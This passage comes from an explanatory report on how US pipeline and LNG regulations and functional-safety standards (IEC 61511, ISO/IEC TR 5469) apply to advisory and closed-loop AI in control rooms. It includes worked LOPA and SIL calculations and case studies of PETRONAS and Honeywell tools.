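PHMSA published the US control-room rules on 3 December 2009, almost eight months before the Marshall rupture. The rules grew out of a 2005 NTSB study of SCADA systems and a 2006 act of Congress.

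The duties took effect too late to apply that night. The oil-pipeline rule, 49 CFR 195.446 (*Control room management* in the eCFR, the government's online text), gave companies until 1 August 2011 to write their procedures. They had to implement the procedures on roles, shift handovers and change management by 1 October 2011, and those on alarms, working hours and most training by 1 August 2012. The gas-pipeline counterpart is 49 CFR 192.631, and the NTSB described the two sets of requirements as similar.

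The Marshall spill influenced a later addition to the control-room rule. The NTSB found that Enbridge had trained its operators individually, never as a team with the analysts and shift leads, and it recommended that PHMSA require team training. The rule now requires this training, with a deadline of 23 January 2018.

The rule covers companies that have a "controller" (its term for the control-room operator) who monitors and controls a pipeline through SCADA. PHMSA's definition requires the controller to be a qualified individual, which rules out software. Read literally, the rule would not apply to a pipeline with no controller, so such a pipeline would not break it. PHMSA would be unlikely to accept this argument from a company that had emptied its control room, but the rule does not explicitly forbid doing so.

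### What the duties would mean for AI

A company must define what its controllers may decide in normal operation and what they must do in abnormal situations and emergencies. If it uses advisory AI, it should therefore state whether a controller may reject a recommendation without approval. The operators at Marshall had written authority and still deferred to the analyst, so written authority is not enough. Closed-loop AI would require a more detailed division of authority, including which setpoints the AI may change and when the controller has to take over.

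The company must also define the roles, responsibilities and qualifications of anyone else who may direct or overrule a controller's technical actions. This clause fits the shift leads and supervisor at Marshall well. Closed-loop AI overrules a controller when it reverses the controller's command, but advisory AI does not if controllers are really free to ignore it. Software has no qualifications in the ordinary sense, so the most natural way to comply for closed-loop AI would be to name an engineer responsible for its limits and settings.

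Each year the company must test its communication plan for running the pipeline manually, along with any backup SCADA system. Advisory AI does little to change the need for this test, because people still carry out every action. Closed-loop AI makes the test much more important, since staff might otherwise go for months without controlling the line themselves. The rule sets only a minimum, and testing a communication plan once a year gives staff little practice. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with full autonomy, because a company cannot operate a pipeline manually without people who know how.

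The company needs a written plan for managing alarms. Every month it must identify safety-related points that have given false alarms, or whose alarms or readings staff have suppressed or overridden for longer than the work required. Every year it must check that the alarm limits are correct. An advisory AI that ranks or hides alarms would come under this review, and the company would have to know which alarms the AI had hidden and why. Closed-loop AI may also correct a fault before it triggers an alarm, so a slowly failing pump could go unnoticed until the AI can no longer compensate for it.

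At least once a year, the company must also measure how much activity it directs to each controller, to make sure controllers have time to analyse alarms and react. Recommendations from advisory AI add to that activity, even if they save time overall. Closed-loop AI would probably lower the average workload, but the work would be hardest when the AI hands back control in the middle of an upset, so a sensible company would measure the workload at those moments separately.

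The fatigue provisions require a maximum number of working hours, training for controllers and supervisors, and shift patterns that leave time for eight hours of continuous sleep. Software doesn't get tired, which is an advantage on night shifts, but a person who monitors closed-loop AI and can take over from it is still a controller, so the limits on hours still apply. They also apply to controllers who use advisory AI.

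US rules require pipeline companies to coordinate changes that could affect the control room with the people who work there. The detailed provisions of this requirement deal mainly with physical changes to the pipeline, but its opening sentence is broad enough to include a new version of an AI model. The Marshall spill shows why coordination matters even for advisory software. Enbridge had closed valves at another pump station for an inspection, and nobody updated the MBS to match until the first restart was under way, which made its output less credible. Closed-loop AI that kept learning while in service would change constantly, so to comply, a company would probably have to freeze each version and tell the controllers before installing the next.

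After a reportable accident, the company must examine whether control-room actions contributed and correct any deficiencies in areas such as fatigue, procedures and the SCADA system. AI is not on the list, but faulty advice from it could count as a procedural problem, and a faulty automatic action as a SCADA problem. In either case, investigators would need a record of what data the AI received and what it did with them.

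Training must use a simulator or a tabletop exercise to cover abnormal conditions that occur together or in sequence. Enbridge's operators practised leaks on simulators every year, but these did not reproduce MBS alarms, so staff never practised interpreting the alarms they misjudged during the spill. A company with advisory AI should include it in the exercises and sometimes make it give bad advice. With closed-loop AI, controllers need to practise taking over from it, and the team exercises should include the engineers who maintain it.

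None of these provisions prohibits advisory or closed-loop AI. They assume a human controller, and several would be meaningless without one, but they do not require the controller to approve each action. PHMSA also requires companies that use software to detect leaks on oil pipelines to follow an industry standard, API RP 1130. The 2007 edition, which the NTSB quotes, describes automatic evaluation of an alarm's cause as desirable. A company that wanted AI to do the analyst's job could cite that standard in support.

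### LNG plants must keep someone at the controls

The rules for LNG plants, 49 CFR Part 193, come closer to a ban on full autonomy. Under section 193.2441, each control centre must have staff "in continuous attendance" while any equipment under its control is operating. The only exception is when another continuously attended control centre is controlling the equipment. The preceding paragraph of the section, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, requires that staff be able to operate the required automatic shutdown systems from the control centre.

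In May 2020 an LNG company began running a plant in Tennessee with a single operator on duty, who sometimes left the control centre to do other work. While the operator was away, staff at another site watched the plant's alarms and would call if one went off, but they could not control anything at the plant. The company argued that this was enough because the plant could shut itself down automatically. State regulators disagreed and asked PHMSA for a ruling.

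PHMSA (2020) sided with the state. Somebody has to be in the control centre the whole time, apart from short breaks nearby, unless people at another centre can control the equipment. The letter applies only to the facts of that case and has no general legal force, but its reading follows closely from the wording of the regulation. By the same reasoning, a company could leave an LNG plant's control room empty under closed-loop AI only if people in a distant control room could take control of the plant, rather than just watch its alarms.

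The regulation requires a person to be present but sets no minimum for what that person must do, so closed-loop AI could adjust every setpoint in the plant while an operator watched. Attendance alone is therefore a weak safeguard. Freeport's control-room staff were on duty throughout the five days the LNG was warming.

Other sections assign particular tasks to people. eCFR's *Operations* requires companies to monitor hazardous equipment by watching or listening for alarms from an attended control centre, or by inspecting or testing the equipment periodically. The most explicit requirement for human action in the operating rules is that LNG transfer procedures must provide for staff to stop the flow manually before a tank overfills. Somebody must also be present throughout any cargo transfer. AI could advise on loading a tanker truck, or even regulate the flow, but the procedures would still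 have to assign a person to stop it in time.

The company may use automatic security systems around the plant, but the eCFR's *Security monitoring* requires them to send their data to an attended location. Another eCFR section requires the company to check that staff have no physical condition that would impair their work. That duty does not forbid automation, but it cannot sensibly be applied to software.

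OSHA (2021), the federal workplace-safety agency, concluded that its process safety standard does not apply to LNG plants under PHMSA's jurisdiction. For those plants, Part 193 is therefore the main federal text on who must be in the control room.

### What machines may already do alone

The same regulations allow machines to take drastic action without human approval. The pump station at Marshall shut down automatically within seconds of the rupture and was the only part of the system to respond correctly that evening. Part 193 requires some automatic shutdown systems in LNG plants.

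In April 2022 PHMSA published a rule that requires rupture-mitigation valves on many new and replaced pipelines. A company can install automatic shut-off valves, which close on a signal such as a sharp drop in pressure, or remote-control valves, which close when someone in the control room sends a command. It may also propose an equivalent technology if it notifies PHMSA at least 90 days in advance and submits a technical and safety evaluation.

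Companies normally have to close these valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. That limit alone would not have helped at Marshall, where staff took 17 hours to identify the rupture and about a minute to close the valves. A remote-control valve closes only when someone decides to close it. An automatic valve could have isolated the break on the first evening, but the staff might still have reopened it in the morning to clear what they thought was column separation.

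Like other conventional controls, an automatic valve follows a rule that engineers set in advance. Its only action is to close, which usually makes a pipeline safer. However, according to PHMSA, a company may plan to keep a valve open for longer if it can show that closing it would endanger the public.

Restarting a pipeline differs from stopping one because somebody must first be confident that the pipe is intact. Giving AI more freedom to stop a line than to start one would be consistent with the existing rules and with the lesson of Marshall. However, the regulations do not make this distinction for AI, and frequent unnecessary stops also carry risks.

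### The proposals of 2026

PHMSA has proposed several changes this year, mostly to reduce costs. In April, it proposed giving companies 90 days, instead of the current 14, to get the new valves working after a pipeline enters service. Gas-industry groups had asked for the change, and PHMSA agreed that bad weather and the work of connecting valves to SCADA can make the current deadline hard to meet. The agency expects the change to save companies a total of $20,877 a year. It would not affect the rules on who or what may close a valve.

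A second April proposal would confirm that companies can use drones and satellites to patrol pipeline routes, with estimated savings of $26.2 million a year. PHMSA had tried to make this change directly in July 2025, but withdrew it after objections, including from the Pipeline Safety Trust, an advocacy group. The proposal does not change control-room duties, but its approach could serve as a model for AI, because PHMSA describes the patrol requirement as technology-neutral and makes the company responsible for choosing a tool that can detect the relevant dangers. A similar control-room rule would specify how quickly a company must recognise a rupture and allow either a person or a program to do so.

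The revision of the LNG rules could matter more. PHMSA asked for ideas in May 2025 and held a public meeting that October. The American Gas Association (2025) and five other trade groups submitted joint comments with sections on outdated or unnecessary regulations and on redesigning Part 193. PHMSA's *PIPES Act 2020 Web Chart* (2026) lists 30 September as the planned publication date for a proposed rule. The planned move to the 2026 edition of the industry's LNG standard would modernise much of the rules' technical basis, but it would not by itself settle whether an AI could replace an attended control centre. Until PHMSA issues a final rule, the attendance requirement remains in force.

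The Senate's PIPELINE Safety Act would renew PHMSA's funding through fiscal year 2030 and raise the maximum penalty for a single violation from $272,926 to $400,000. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Section-by-Section Analysis of the Pipeline Safety Act of 2025* lists dozens of measures on modernising the rules, streamlining oversight and transporting new gases, but none addresses AI in control rooms.

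Some of the bill's provisions could still give an LNG company a way to replace continuous attendance with AI. The bill would have PHMSA invite proposals for alternative safety technologies that meet the intent of an existing regulation and are at least as safe, and the agency could then write rules to allow them. It would also extend by five years a programme in which companies test new approaches to safety, and set a timetable for decisions on special permits, which exempt a company from a particular requirement. The alternative technologies and the approaches tested in the programme would have to be at least as safe as the present rules require, but the Senate Commerce Committee does not specify how a company should measure that for an AI.

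## What safety standards demand of a protective system

The Senate's pipeline bill would let companies replace a safety rule with an alternative that is at least as safe. Process engineers can already quantify such a comparison using two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC): IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511, which adapts it to plants that process oil, gas and chemicals. Engineers use them to decide how reliable a safety system has to be and then to demonstrate that it is that reliable. With machine learning, the main difficulty is demonstrating the reliability.

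### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

A team first lists the hazards by going through the plant's drawings and asking what could go wrong at each point, such as a blocked outlet that lets pressure build up in a vessel. For each hazard, the team estimates how bad the outcome would be and how often something would set it off.

The company also sets a tolerable frequency for each kind of accident, with lower frequencies for worse accidents. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, describes tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a particular context, given the current state of the art. The tolerable frequency is therefore a judgement, and two companies with identical plants may choose different ones.

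The team then counts the protection layers. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it will not work when it is needed. A layer with a PFD of 0.1 fails one time in ten, so it makes the accident ten times rarer. If the layers are independent, the team can multiply:

f_accident = f_start × PFD_1 × PFD_2 × … × PFD_n

Engineers call this layer-of-protection analysis, or LOPA. If the answer is higher than the tolerable frequency, they close the gap with a safety instrumented system, and the size of the gap determines its safety integrity level (SIL). These are the bands for a system that has to act no more than about once a year, as is normal for a trip in a gas plant:

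| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Accidents become rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve. If the valve often sticks, the function does not meet SIL 2, even if the computer is certified.

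The PFD calculation covers random failures, such as a part wearing out. Programming errors and wrong specifications cause "systematic" failures, which recur under the same conditions until someone changes the design. Tables of component data don't give rates for these failures, so the standards also require written specifications, controlled changes and checks of the software, all of which get stricter as the SIL rises.

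### An overpressure in numbers

Take a gas separator whose pressure controller fails, so that the pressure starts to climb. All the figures here are illustrative.

Suppose this happens once in ten years. An alarm sounds, and the operator has 20 minutes to cut the feed but fails to do so one time in ten. A relief valve fails one time in a hundred. Without any other safeguard, the vessel would burst with a frequency of

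0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. A burst could kill several people, and the company tolerates it only once in 200,000 years (0.000005 per year). The safety instrumented system must therefore make the accident at least 20 times rarer. That is a PFD of 0.05 or less, which falls within SIL 1.

To estimate the PFD of the system it plans to buy, the company can use a simple approximation:

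PFD ≈ λT / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices, and T is the time between tests. On average a hidden failure occurs halfway between two tests, so the system is out of action for half the interval. If the sensor, logic and valve together have 0.08 such failures a year and staff test them annually, the PFD is 0.04. The accident frequency becomes

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.000004 per year

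or once in 250,000 years, which is just good enough.

Freeport shows how easily such a result can be wrong. The relief valve at Freeport worked in the laboratory, but once someone had left its inlet closed, its PFD was 1. In this example, the same mistake would raise the accident frequency from once in 250,000 years to once in 2,500 years, and operators would see no difference on the control-room screen.

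The figure for the operator is the least certain of the four. At Marshall, staff had alarms in front of them for hours, and crediting their response with a tenfold reduction in risk would have been generous. British regulators have had doubts about how companies do these calculations. After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, an official task group recommended LOPA as a more consistent way to choose SILs. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, funded by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, then examined how fuel-storage companies were carrying out LOPA, partly to find what needed improvement.

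### How much credit AI can earn

Suppose the company uses closed-loop AI to control the pressure, and the AI has also learned to cut the feed when the pressure rises too far. This alone does not justify counting the AI as another protection layer and multiplying by another 0.1, or by 0.001 if it did well in trials.

IEC 61511 caps the risk reduction credited to anything in the ordinary control system at a factor of ten, as consultant Ed Marszal explains in Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*. Allowing more would treat the control system as SIL-rated when it has not met the requirements for that rating. The same cap applies to AI that runs in the control system, however good its record.

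The standard also limits how reliable a company may assume its control system to be when it calculates how often accidents start. The best rate that it can claim is 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, or

0.00001 × 8,760 = 0.088 per year

which is about once in 11 years. A company that wants to assume a better rate has to treat the controller as SIL 1 safety equipment. According to Kenexis, this clause sets off the same complaint at every LOPA meeting.

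AI could easily cause an overpressure more often than once every ten years. If it caused one every two years, the vessel would burst once in 50,000 years, four times as often as the company tolerates, even with the safety system unchanged. The AI's mistakes therefore affect the calculated risk even if the AI earns no credit as a safeguard.

Independence is a bigger obstacle than the cap. The AI can act as a safeguard only if something else started the event. Suppose a faulty sensor reads low, and the AI raises the pressure to compensate. As long as it believes the sensor, it has no reason to cut the feed. Let β be the share of overpressures that come from an error of this kind, and q the AI's PFD in all other cases. Its real PFD is then

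PFD_AI = β + (1 − β)·q

With β = 0.5 and q = 0.1, this comes to 0.55. The AI prevents fewer than half of the accidents it is needed to stop, and a team that used 0.1 in the calculation would underestimate the accident frequency by a factor of 5.5. If the AI starts every overpressure, β is 1 and the AI provides no protection. Nobody knows β in advance for a new AI, so the safe choice is to give it no credit in any scenario it can start.

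IEC 61511 lets the control system appear twice in one scenario, for example as the cause and as one of the layers, but the two parts have to be independent. Kenexis warns that the "hot standby", or spare computer, in a plant's control system does not count as redundancy. A standby that runs the same program on the same readings will repeat the same mistake, and so will a second copy of an AI model. Two models from different teams would be better, but if both teams trained on the same plant's records, neither model will have learned from an event that never happened there.

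AI can also weaken the operator's layer. The tenfold credit assumes that the operator gets an alarm and can judge it without the AI's help. If the AI ranks the alarms or supplies the diagnosis, as the analyst did at Marshall, one error can defeat both the AI and the operator. Without any credit for the operator, the vessel in the example would burst once in 25,000 years on average, and the company would need a SIL 2 system with a PFD of 0.005 to meet its limit. It would be much cheaper to keep one alarm on its own sensor, independent of the AI.

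A human supervisor does not always make a system safer. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it is going so slowly, unaware that there is black ice on the road. A control-room operator could likewise override a cautious AI without knowing about the hazard it is responding to.

### Why learned software is hard to certify

A company might instead want the AI to be the safety system and achieve its own SIL. A conventional trip is easy to assess because its specification may be a single sentence, such as "if the pressure exceeds 75 bar, close the inlet". The code implements that rule, and a test can check it directly. TR 5469 explains why learned software is different. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

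With machine learning, the choice of training data largely replaces the specification, so an assessor has no written requirement that explains why the AI keeps the inlet open at 74 bar. The safeguards are also hard to separate. Engineers can add a response to one hazard in ordinary safety software and test it alone, but training a neural network on new examples of blocked outlets may change how it responds to a frozen sensor, so they have to retest everything after each addition.

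The AI will also meet conditions that its training data did not include. A well-run plant has few records of the situations in which a safety system needs to be right. For example, the data may include high pressures and high liquid levels, but never both together, because the operators always avoided that combination. A program that checks each reading against its usual range would not flag the combination. According to TR 5469, simple limits of this kind are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, especially for a system with many inputs. The AI's own confidence is also unreliable, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

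Even a well-tested model can become less accurate after the plant changes. A technician may replace a sensor with one that reads slightly higher, or summer temperatures may fall outside the range in the training data. Engineers call this data drift. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and correct outputs changes. If a maintenance crew fits a larger valve, the same opening lets more gas through, and the response that the AI learned is now too strong. Such a change can also make a conventional trip point wrong, but an engineer then has only one number to recalculate, whereas retraining an AI produces a new model to which the old test results no longer apply. An AI that keeps learning in service differs more and more from the version that was tested.

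That leaves testing. If a system's PFD is p, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the PFD is below p, a company needs enough passes to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

29 tests without a failure would support a PFD below 0.1, the threshold for SIL 1. SIL 2 requires 299 such tests and SIL 3 requires 2,995. In the example, a real overpressure occurs once every ten years, so one plant would take about 3,000 years to experience 299 of them.

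A simulator could run that many in an afternoon. But the statistics hold only if the test cases resemble what the AI will meet in service, as TR 5469 acknowledges, and for rare accidents nobody can be sure that they do. TR 5469 recommends checking that the data cover every hazard the study identified and all reasonable variations of it, that there are enough varied cases, and that small changes in the input do not alter the result. It also suggests including rare but severe events in proportion to their risk rather than their frequency. Following this advice may be enough to make a persuasive case for SIL 1. For SIL 3, a company would need thousands of realistic abnormal events, and the simulator's builders would have to invent most of them.

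Conventional safety systems could not pass this test either if they had to rely on it alone, but engineers can also read their logic and calculate the hardware's failure rate from data on its parts. The main disadvantage of a large neural network is that nobody can yet read it in the same way.

Engineers can read and check some learned software. If a formula with three coefficients fitted to plant data makes physical sense, for example, they can treat it like any other program. The committee also mentions that people sometimes extract what a model has learned and rewrite it as ordinary software. This looks like the most promising use of AI for safety functions, because the company could use patterns found with AI, such as an early sign of a blocked outlet, and an assessor would only have to certify a rule.

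### TR 5469 and its successor

The committee's main proposal is a classification that depends on what the AI does and how well engineers can verify it. The first part has four usage levels, two of which it divides further:

- **Level A:** the AI is part of a working safety system, either making decisions (A1) or only helping, for instance with diagnostics (A2).
- **Level B:** engineers use AI to develop the safety system, but it plays no part once the system is running.
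- **Level C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act.
- **Level D:** the AI is outside the safety function, and enough separation exists that it cannot affect it.

The second part has three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, they cover only some of what is needed, but engineers know of extra methods that can cover the rest. Class III is AI for which no such methods exist. The committee expects deep-learning models to fall mostly into Class II or III.

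Closed-loop AI on the separator would be at Level C, because its decisions affect how often the pressure gets too high. A company that wanted to call it Level D would struggle to show that an AI which sets a vessel's pressure has no effect on the vessel's pressure trip. Advisory AI probably belongs at Level C as well, since operators act on its recommendations.

When the committee published the report in January 2024, it knew of no adequate methods for Class III AI at Levels A to C. Read strictly, this applies even to a large neural network that only adjusts setpoints and has a conventional safety system beneath it. The classification table also restricts Levels A to C to models that have finished learning before they enter service. Elsewhere, the committee is less strict and asks only for very careful consideration before anyone uses a system at those levels that keeps learning in service.

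TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. Its classification is only an example, and the report does not specify what SIL an AI could reach. The committee also notes that the established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it.

The intended successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the project exists because the general safety standards do not fully address AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. ISO and IEC first planned a single document, but they cancelled that project on 6 May 2024 and registered a new Part 1 the same day. The specification now has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples.

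None of the parts appears to be finished. The *Artificial intelligence* page of DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1 as a project and says companies should use it together with the existing safety standards. It will not replace IEC 61511. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* page. The result will be a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

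Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the German sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, gave an insider's view in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* just before the group met in Sydney. He wrote that after an accident today, people would ask why he had risked using AI, but that one day he might have to explain why he had not used it. He also reported that some people want only light regulation of risk reduction below SIL 1. That matters for gas plants because a protective layer in the ordinary control system can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, which keeps it below SIL 1. Kindermann himself wanted AI developers to show how they manage requirements and versions, and to provide solid proof that their concept works.

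### Whether a simple safety system is enough

Perhaps the AI could run the plant without being certified, as long as a conventional trip with its own sensor and valve stops the process if the pressure gets too high. Companies already use this arrangement with control-room operators, who don't have a SIL. TR 5469 explicitly covers non-AI safety functions around equipment that an AI controls. Sharma and Pursiainen cite the report in support of giving AI more autonomy, provided that people can monitor the AI, interrupt it and take back control in time.

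The arithmetic is on their side. Suppose the company assumes that its AI will start one overpressure a year, ten times as many as the old controller. To stay within the tolerable frequency, the safety system needs a PFD of

0.000005 / (1 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.005

which is SIL 2. If such events occur at random, about three plant-years without one would be enough to support the assumption with 95 percent confidence. A few plants could collect that evidence in a year. The company would be paying for better valves and more frequent tests, which is far easier than proving something about a neural network. It would have to start counting again after retraining the model, though, and it could claim the operator's tenfold credit only if the operator really was independent of the AI.

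This argument seems right for overpressure. Engineers know the hazard, a sensor can detect it, and closing the inlet makes the vessel safer. The argument works less well for hazards that lack one of these features.

The hazard study at Freeport did not consider what would happen if both valves were shut, so nobody had designed a trip for it. AI may make such gaps more dangerous, because it can try combinations of valve positions that no operator would have chosen and no study examined. The company could restrict the AI to combinations the study covered. Under HSE's *Control systems* guidance, one job of a plant's control and protection systems is already to block automatic or manual actions that might start a hazard.

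AI can also undermine a trip without touching it. If a vessel can withstand a pressure P_max, the pressure rises at a rate r, and the trip takes a time t to work, then the trip has to act at or below

P_trip = P_max − r·t

Suppose a vessel can withstand 80 bar, its pressure rises at 0.4 bar per second, and the trip takes 10 seconds to stop the rise. The trip can be set no higher than 76 bar, and a cautious engineer might choose 75. If the AI opens two feeds at once, which no operator ever did, the pressure might rise at 0.8 bar per second. Even if the trip works perfectly, the vessel will then reach 83 bar unless the relief valve opens in time.

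One solution is a safety cage, a conventional program that overrules the AI's commands when they go outside safe limits. Fixed limits on each command are often inadequate, because a process with inertia keeps moving after the command changes. TR 5469 describes a more sophisticated version that uses "barrier functions" to identify the states from which the process can still be kept safe, even after the worst command the limits allow. These calculations tend to be conservative. If the limits are too tight, the AI does little more than follow them, and the company gains nothing from using the AI.

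Other damage builds up while every reading stays within its limits. Repeated warming and cooling can crack a heat exchanger, and an AI making small energy savings might change the temperature many times a day for months. A trip set to a maximum temperature would never activate. Inspections and a limit on how fast and how often the AI may change the temperature would help, but somebody first has to recognise that the AI is wearing out the equipment.

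Deliberate attacks expose another gap if the AI and the safety system share a network, because one intruder could reach both. According to Kenexis, IEC 61511 has since 2016 required companies to include such attacks in their risk assessments.

A trip also protects the plant only until someone restarts it, as the staff did at Marshall. A person or an interlock, not the AI, should therefore control permission to restart.

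## AI assistants in the control room: PETRONAS and Borouge

Companies can avoid most of the certification problem by keeping AI away from both the valves and the safety system. The AI gives advice, and a control-room operator decides what to do. PETRONAS, Malaysia's state oil and gas company, uses AI this way during start-up, one of the hardest jobs in an LNG plant. Honeywell, which sells control systems, began with similar assistants and now offers software that can act for the operator.

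Nearly all the evidence comes from these companies and their customers. The trade magazine Control has published the most detailed accounts of Honeywell's products, but its *Honeywell Users Group* page labels the 2026 coverage "Sponsored". Customers' engineers gave some of the most useful details, including an account of a failure, but they spoke at Honeywell's conferences.

### Starting up an LNG plant

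The gas turns to liquid in the main cryogenic heat exchanger, which consists of large bundles of tubes in an aluminium shell, according to Yokogawa's *LNG Liquefaction*. During a start-up, operators have to cool the exchanger from air temperature to that of LNG. Cooling it too fast makes its parts contract at different rates, which may crack them, but cooling it too slowly means the plant uses gas for hours without making anything to sell.

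Operators also have to control several other units at the same time. In *AI-Driven Live Advisory for LNG Plant Start-Up*, PETRONAS product manager Lee explains that a wrong decision or a misunderstanding can cause delays, expensive repairs and lost production. Each operator had developed their own way of starting the plant, and the results varied.

PETRONAS built a tool called STELLAR (Start-up Excellence Live Advisory) to make start-ups more consistent. In November 2021, Bernama's *PETRONAS Earns Global Acclaim for Tech-Digital Solutions* (2021) reported that STELLAR had won an award from the Institution of Chemical Engineers. Gastech's speaker biography *Muhammad Saifuddin Zulkaple* describes work to introduce the tool on all nine trains (complete liquefaction lines) of the company's Malaysia LNG business.

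STELLAR has three parts. A machine-learning model predicts how temperatures in the heat exchanger will respond to the settings that operators control. An optimiser then searches for the settings that would cool the exchanger best, given the plant's current state. Rules drawn from experienced operators and engineers exclude advice that is not feasible for the process or equipment.

Suppose the exchanger may cool by no more than 25 °C an hour and is cooling by 15 °C. The model might predict that opening a valve by another 2 percent would raise the rate to 19 °C, 4 percent to 23 °C and 6 percent to 27 °C. The optimiser would recommend 4 percent. The operator would see the recommended setting and decide whether to make the change. (These numbers are illustrative.)

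The model learned from 3.4 billion data points from more than 1,800 sensors over 20 years, an average of one reading per sensor every five or six minutes. Start-ups are rare, so most of those readings must describe a plant that was running normally or standing still. The number of past start-ups limits what the model can learn about them far more than the number of readings does, which is probably why PETRONAS also needed the operators' rules.

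Lee reports results from ten start-ups. The tool covered "pre-cooldown", the early stage of cooling, and this stage took 44 percent less time than the past average and caused 17 percent less carbon emissions. If both figures cover the same period, emissions per hour rose by about half:

(1 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 1.48

The saving therefore came from finishing sooner, not from running more cleanly.

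A past average is a weak baseline, because a few start-ups with broken equipment could have made it much longer. Lee's more convincing result is that six of the ten start-ups ranked as the best in 20 years at their plants, on criteria that included duration, gas use and how well temperatures stayed within limits. If a plant had 20 earlier start-ups, the next one would be its best by chance only about one time in 21. The start-ups had clearly improved, although engineers probably gave them extra attention, which may explain part of the gain. PETRONAS has not reported how often operators rejected the advice, or whether they were right to.

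Software can also make start-ups consistent without AI. Yokogawa sells software that cools the exchanger automatically by following a fixed procedure, and says this shortens start-ups and avoids damage. A fixed procedure is easier to check than a learned model, but it may adapt less well when the plant is in an unusual state.

### Automatic control at the same complex

PETRONAS also uses AI for more than advice. *Unlocking Value for PETRONAS LNG Complex (PLC) via ARIES* (Mohd Shaari, Nawawi and Che Din, 2023) describes ARIES, a set of seven tools that use machine-learning models for automatic control and have been in service since June 2022. Six save energy in liquefaction, and one manages fuel gas distribution. According to PETRONAS, ARIES works alongside the plants' existing advanced process control and turns surplus boil-off gas, or feed gas that would otherwise be burned as fuel, into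 more LNG.

PETRONAS runs another optimiser, URTO, at the complex as an advisory tool. It ranks production modules by efficiency so that staff can favour the most efficient. The company credits the two systems together with avoiding 88,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2022, so the figure does not show whether automatic control achieved more than advice.

Mohd Shaari and colleagues put the value of ARIES at more than 50 million ringgit (about $11 million) by mid-2023 and its uptime at more than 80 percent. The models may therefore have been off up to a fifth of the time, and the plant had to be able to run without them.

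This division of work makes sense because it gives AI more freedom where errors are easier to reverse, although PETRONAS has not publicly given this as its reason. ARIES saves energy while the plant is running, when data are plentiful and conventional controls can take over if it stops. Start-ups are rare, conditions change by the hour, and a mistake can damage the plant's most important piece of equipment.

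### From past alarms to suggested actions

Alarm-guidance tools instead help operators work out what caused an alarm and what to do about it. Honeywell (2024) announced a project with the oil company Chevron that uses software to search past alarms for recurring patterns and for the operator actions that returned the process to normal. When a similar pattern appears, the software suggests those actions. Price (2024), in *Honeywell and Chevron Partner to Improve AI Process Excursion Response*, reported that the companies particularly wanted to help new and inexperienced operators.

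TotalEnergies tested a similar Honeywell tool on the delayed coker at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The coker heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. The tool combined the alarm history with the plant's piping and instrument diagrams and covered more than 300 measurement points. Its AI models worked offline, and the refinery's experts checked and approved its guidance, according to Control's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026). An operator facing an unfamiliar alarm could read what had happened when it occurred before and which response had worked best.

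For example, if the level in a separator reaches its 70 percent alarm, the tool might show that in the past operators usually cut the feed and the level recovered within ten minutes. The operator would still have to decide whether today's alarm has the same cause.

That decision is hard because the records contain only what people did, not what would have happened if they had done something else. Some disturbances pass by themselves, and whatever the operator did just before will seem to have fixed them. The Marshall spill is a worse case. The first leak alarm there cleared by itself, so software that searched for responses followed by a cleared alarm might have learned to do nothing about leak alarms. Expert review would help only if the reviewers did not make the same mistake, and at Marshall the expert analysts made it.

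Chevron has since put alarm guidance into service. Honeywell's Colin Hams said it made responses faster, more accurate and more consistent, but gave no figures (Control, *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release*, 2026). TotalEnergies was still evaluating its version in June 2026.

### Twelve minutes' warning

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, a commercial product since March 2026, is meant to warn operators before an alarm goes off. Honeywell (2026) says that in pilots the assistant gave warnings an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead, and that it uses language models to analyse knowledge about each site and advise operators.

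TotalEnergies used it to forecast drops in steam pressure. Steam drives a compressor on the coker, and if the pressure falls too far the compressor trips, which can shut down the unit and force the refinery to flare gas. Operators can prevent this by cutting off steam to less important equipment, but they need time to choose which.

The forecasting model considers how far the pressure is from its limit, how fast it is falling, and whether the fall is speeding up. A simple formula shows why all three matter. If d is the distance to the limit, r the rate of fall and a its acceleration, the time t until the pressure reaches the limit satisfies

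d = r·t + ½·a·t²

If the pressure has 6 bar to spare and falls at a steady 0.3 bar a minute, the margin will last 20 minutes. If the fall also speeds up by 0.03 bar a minute every minute, the margin will last only about 12 minutes. The actual model learned to forecast from plant data and also accounts for how erratic the pressure is, but it serves the same purpose.

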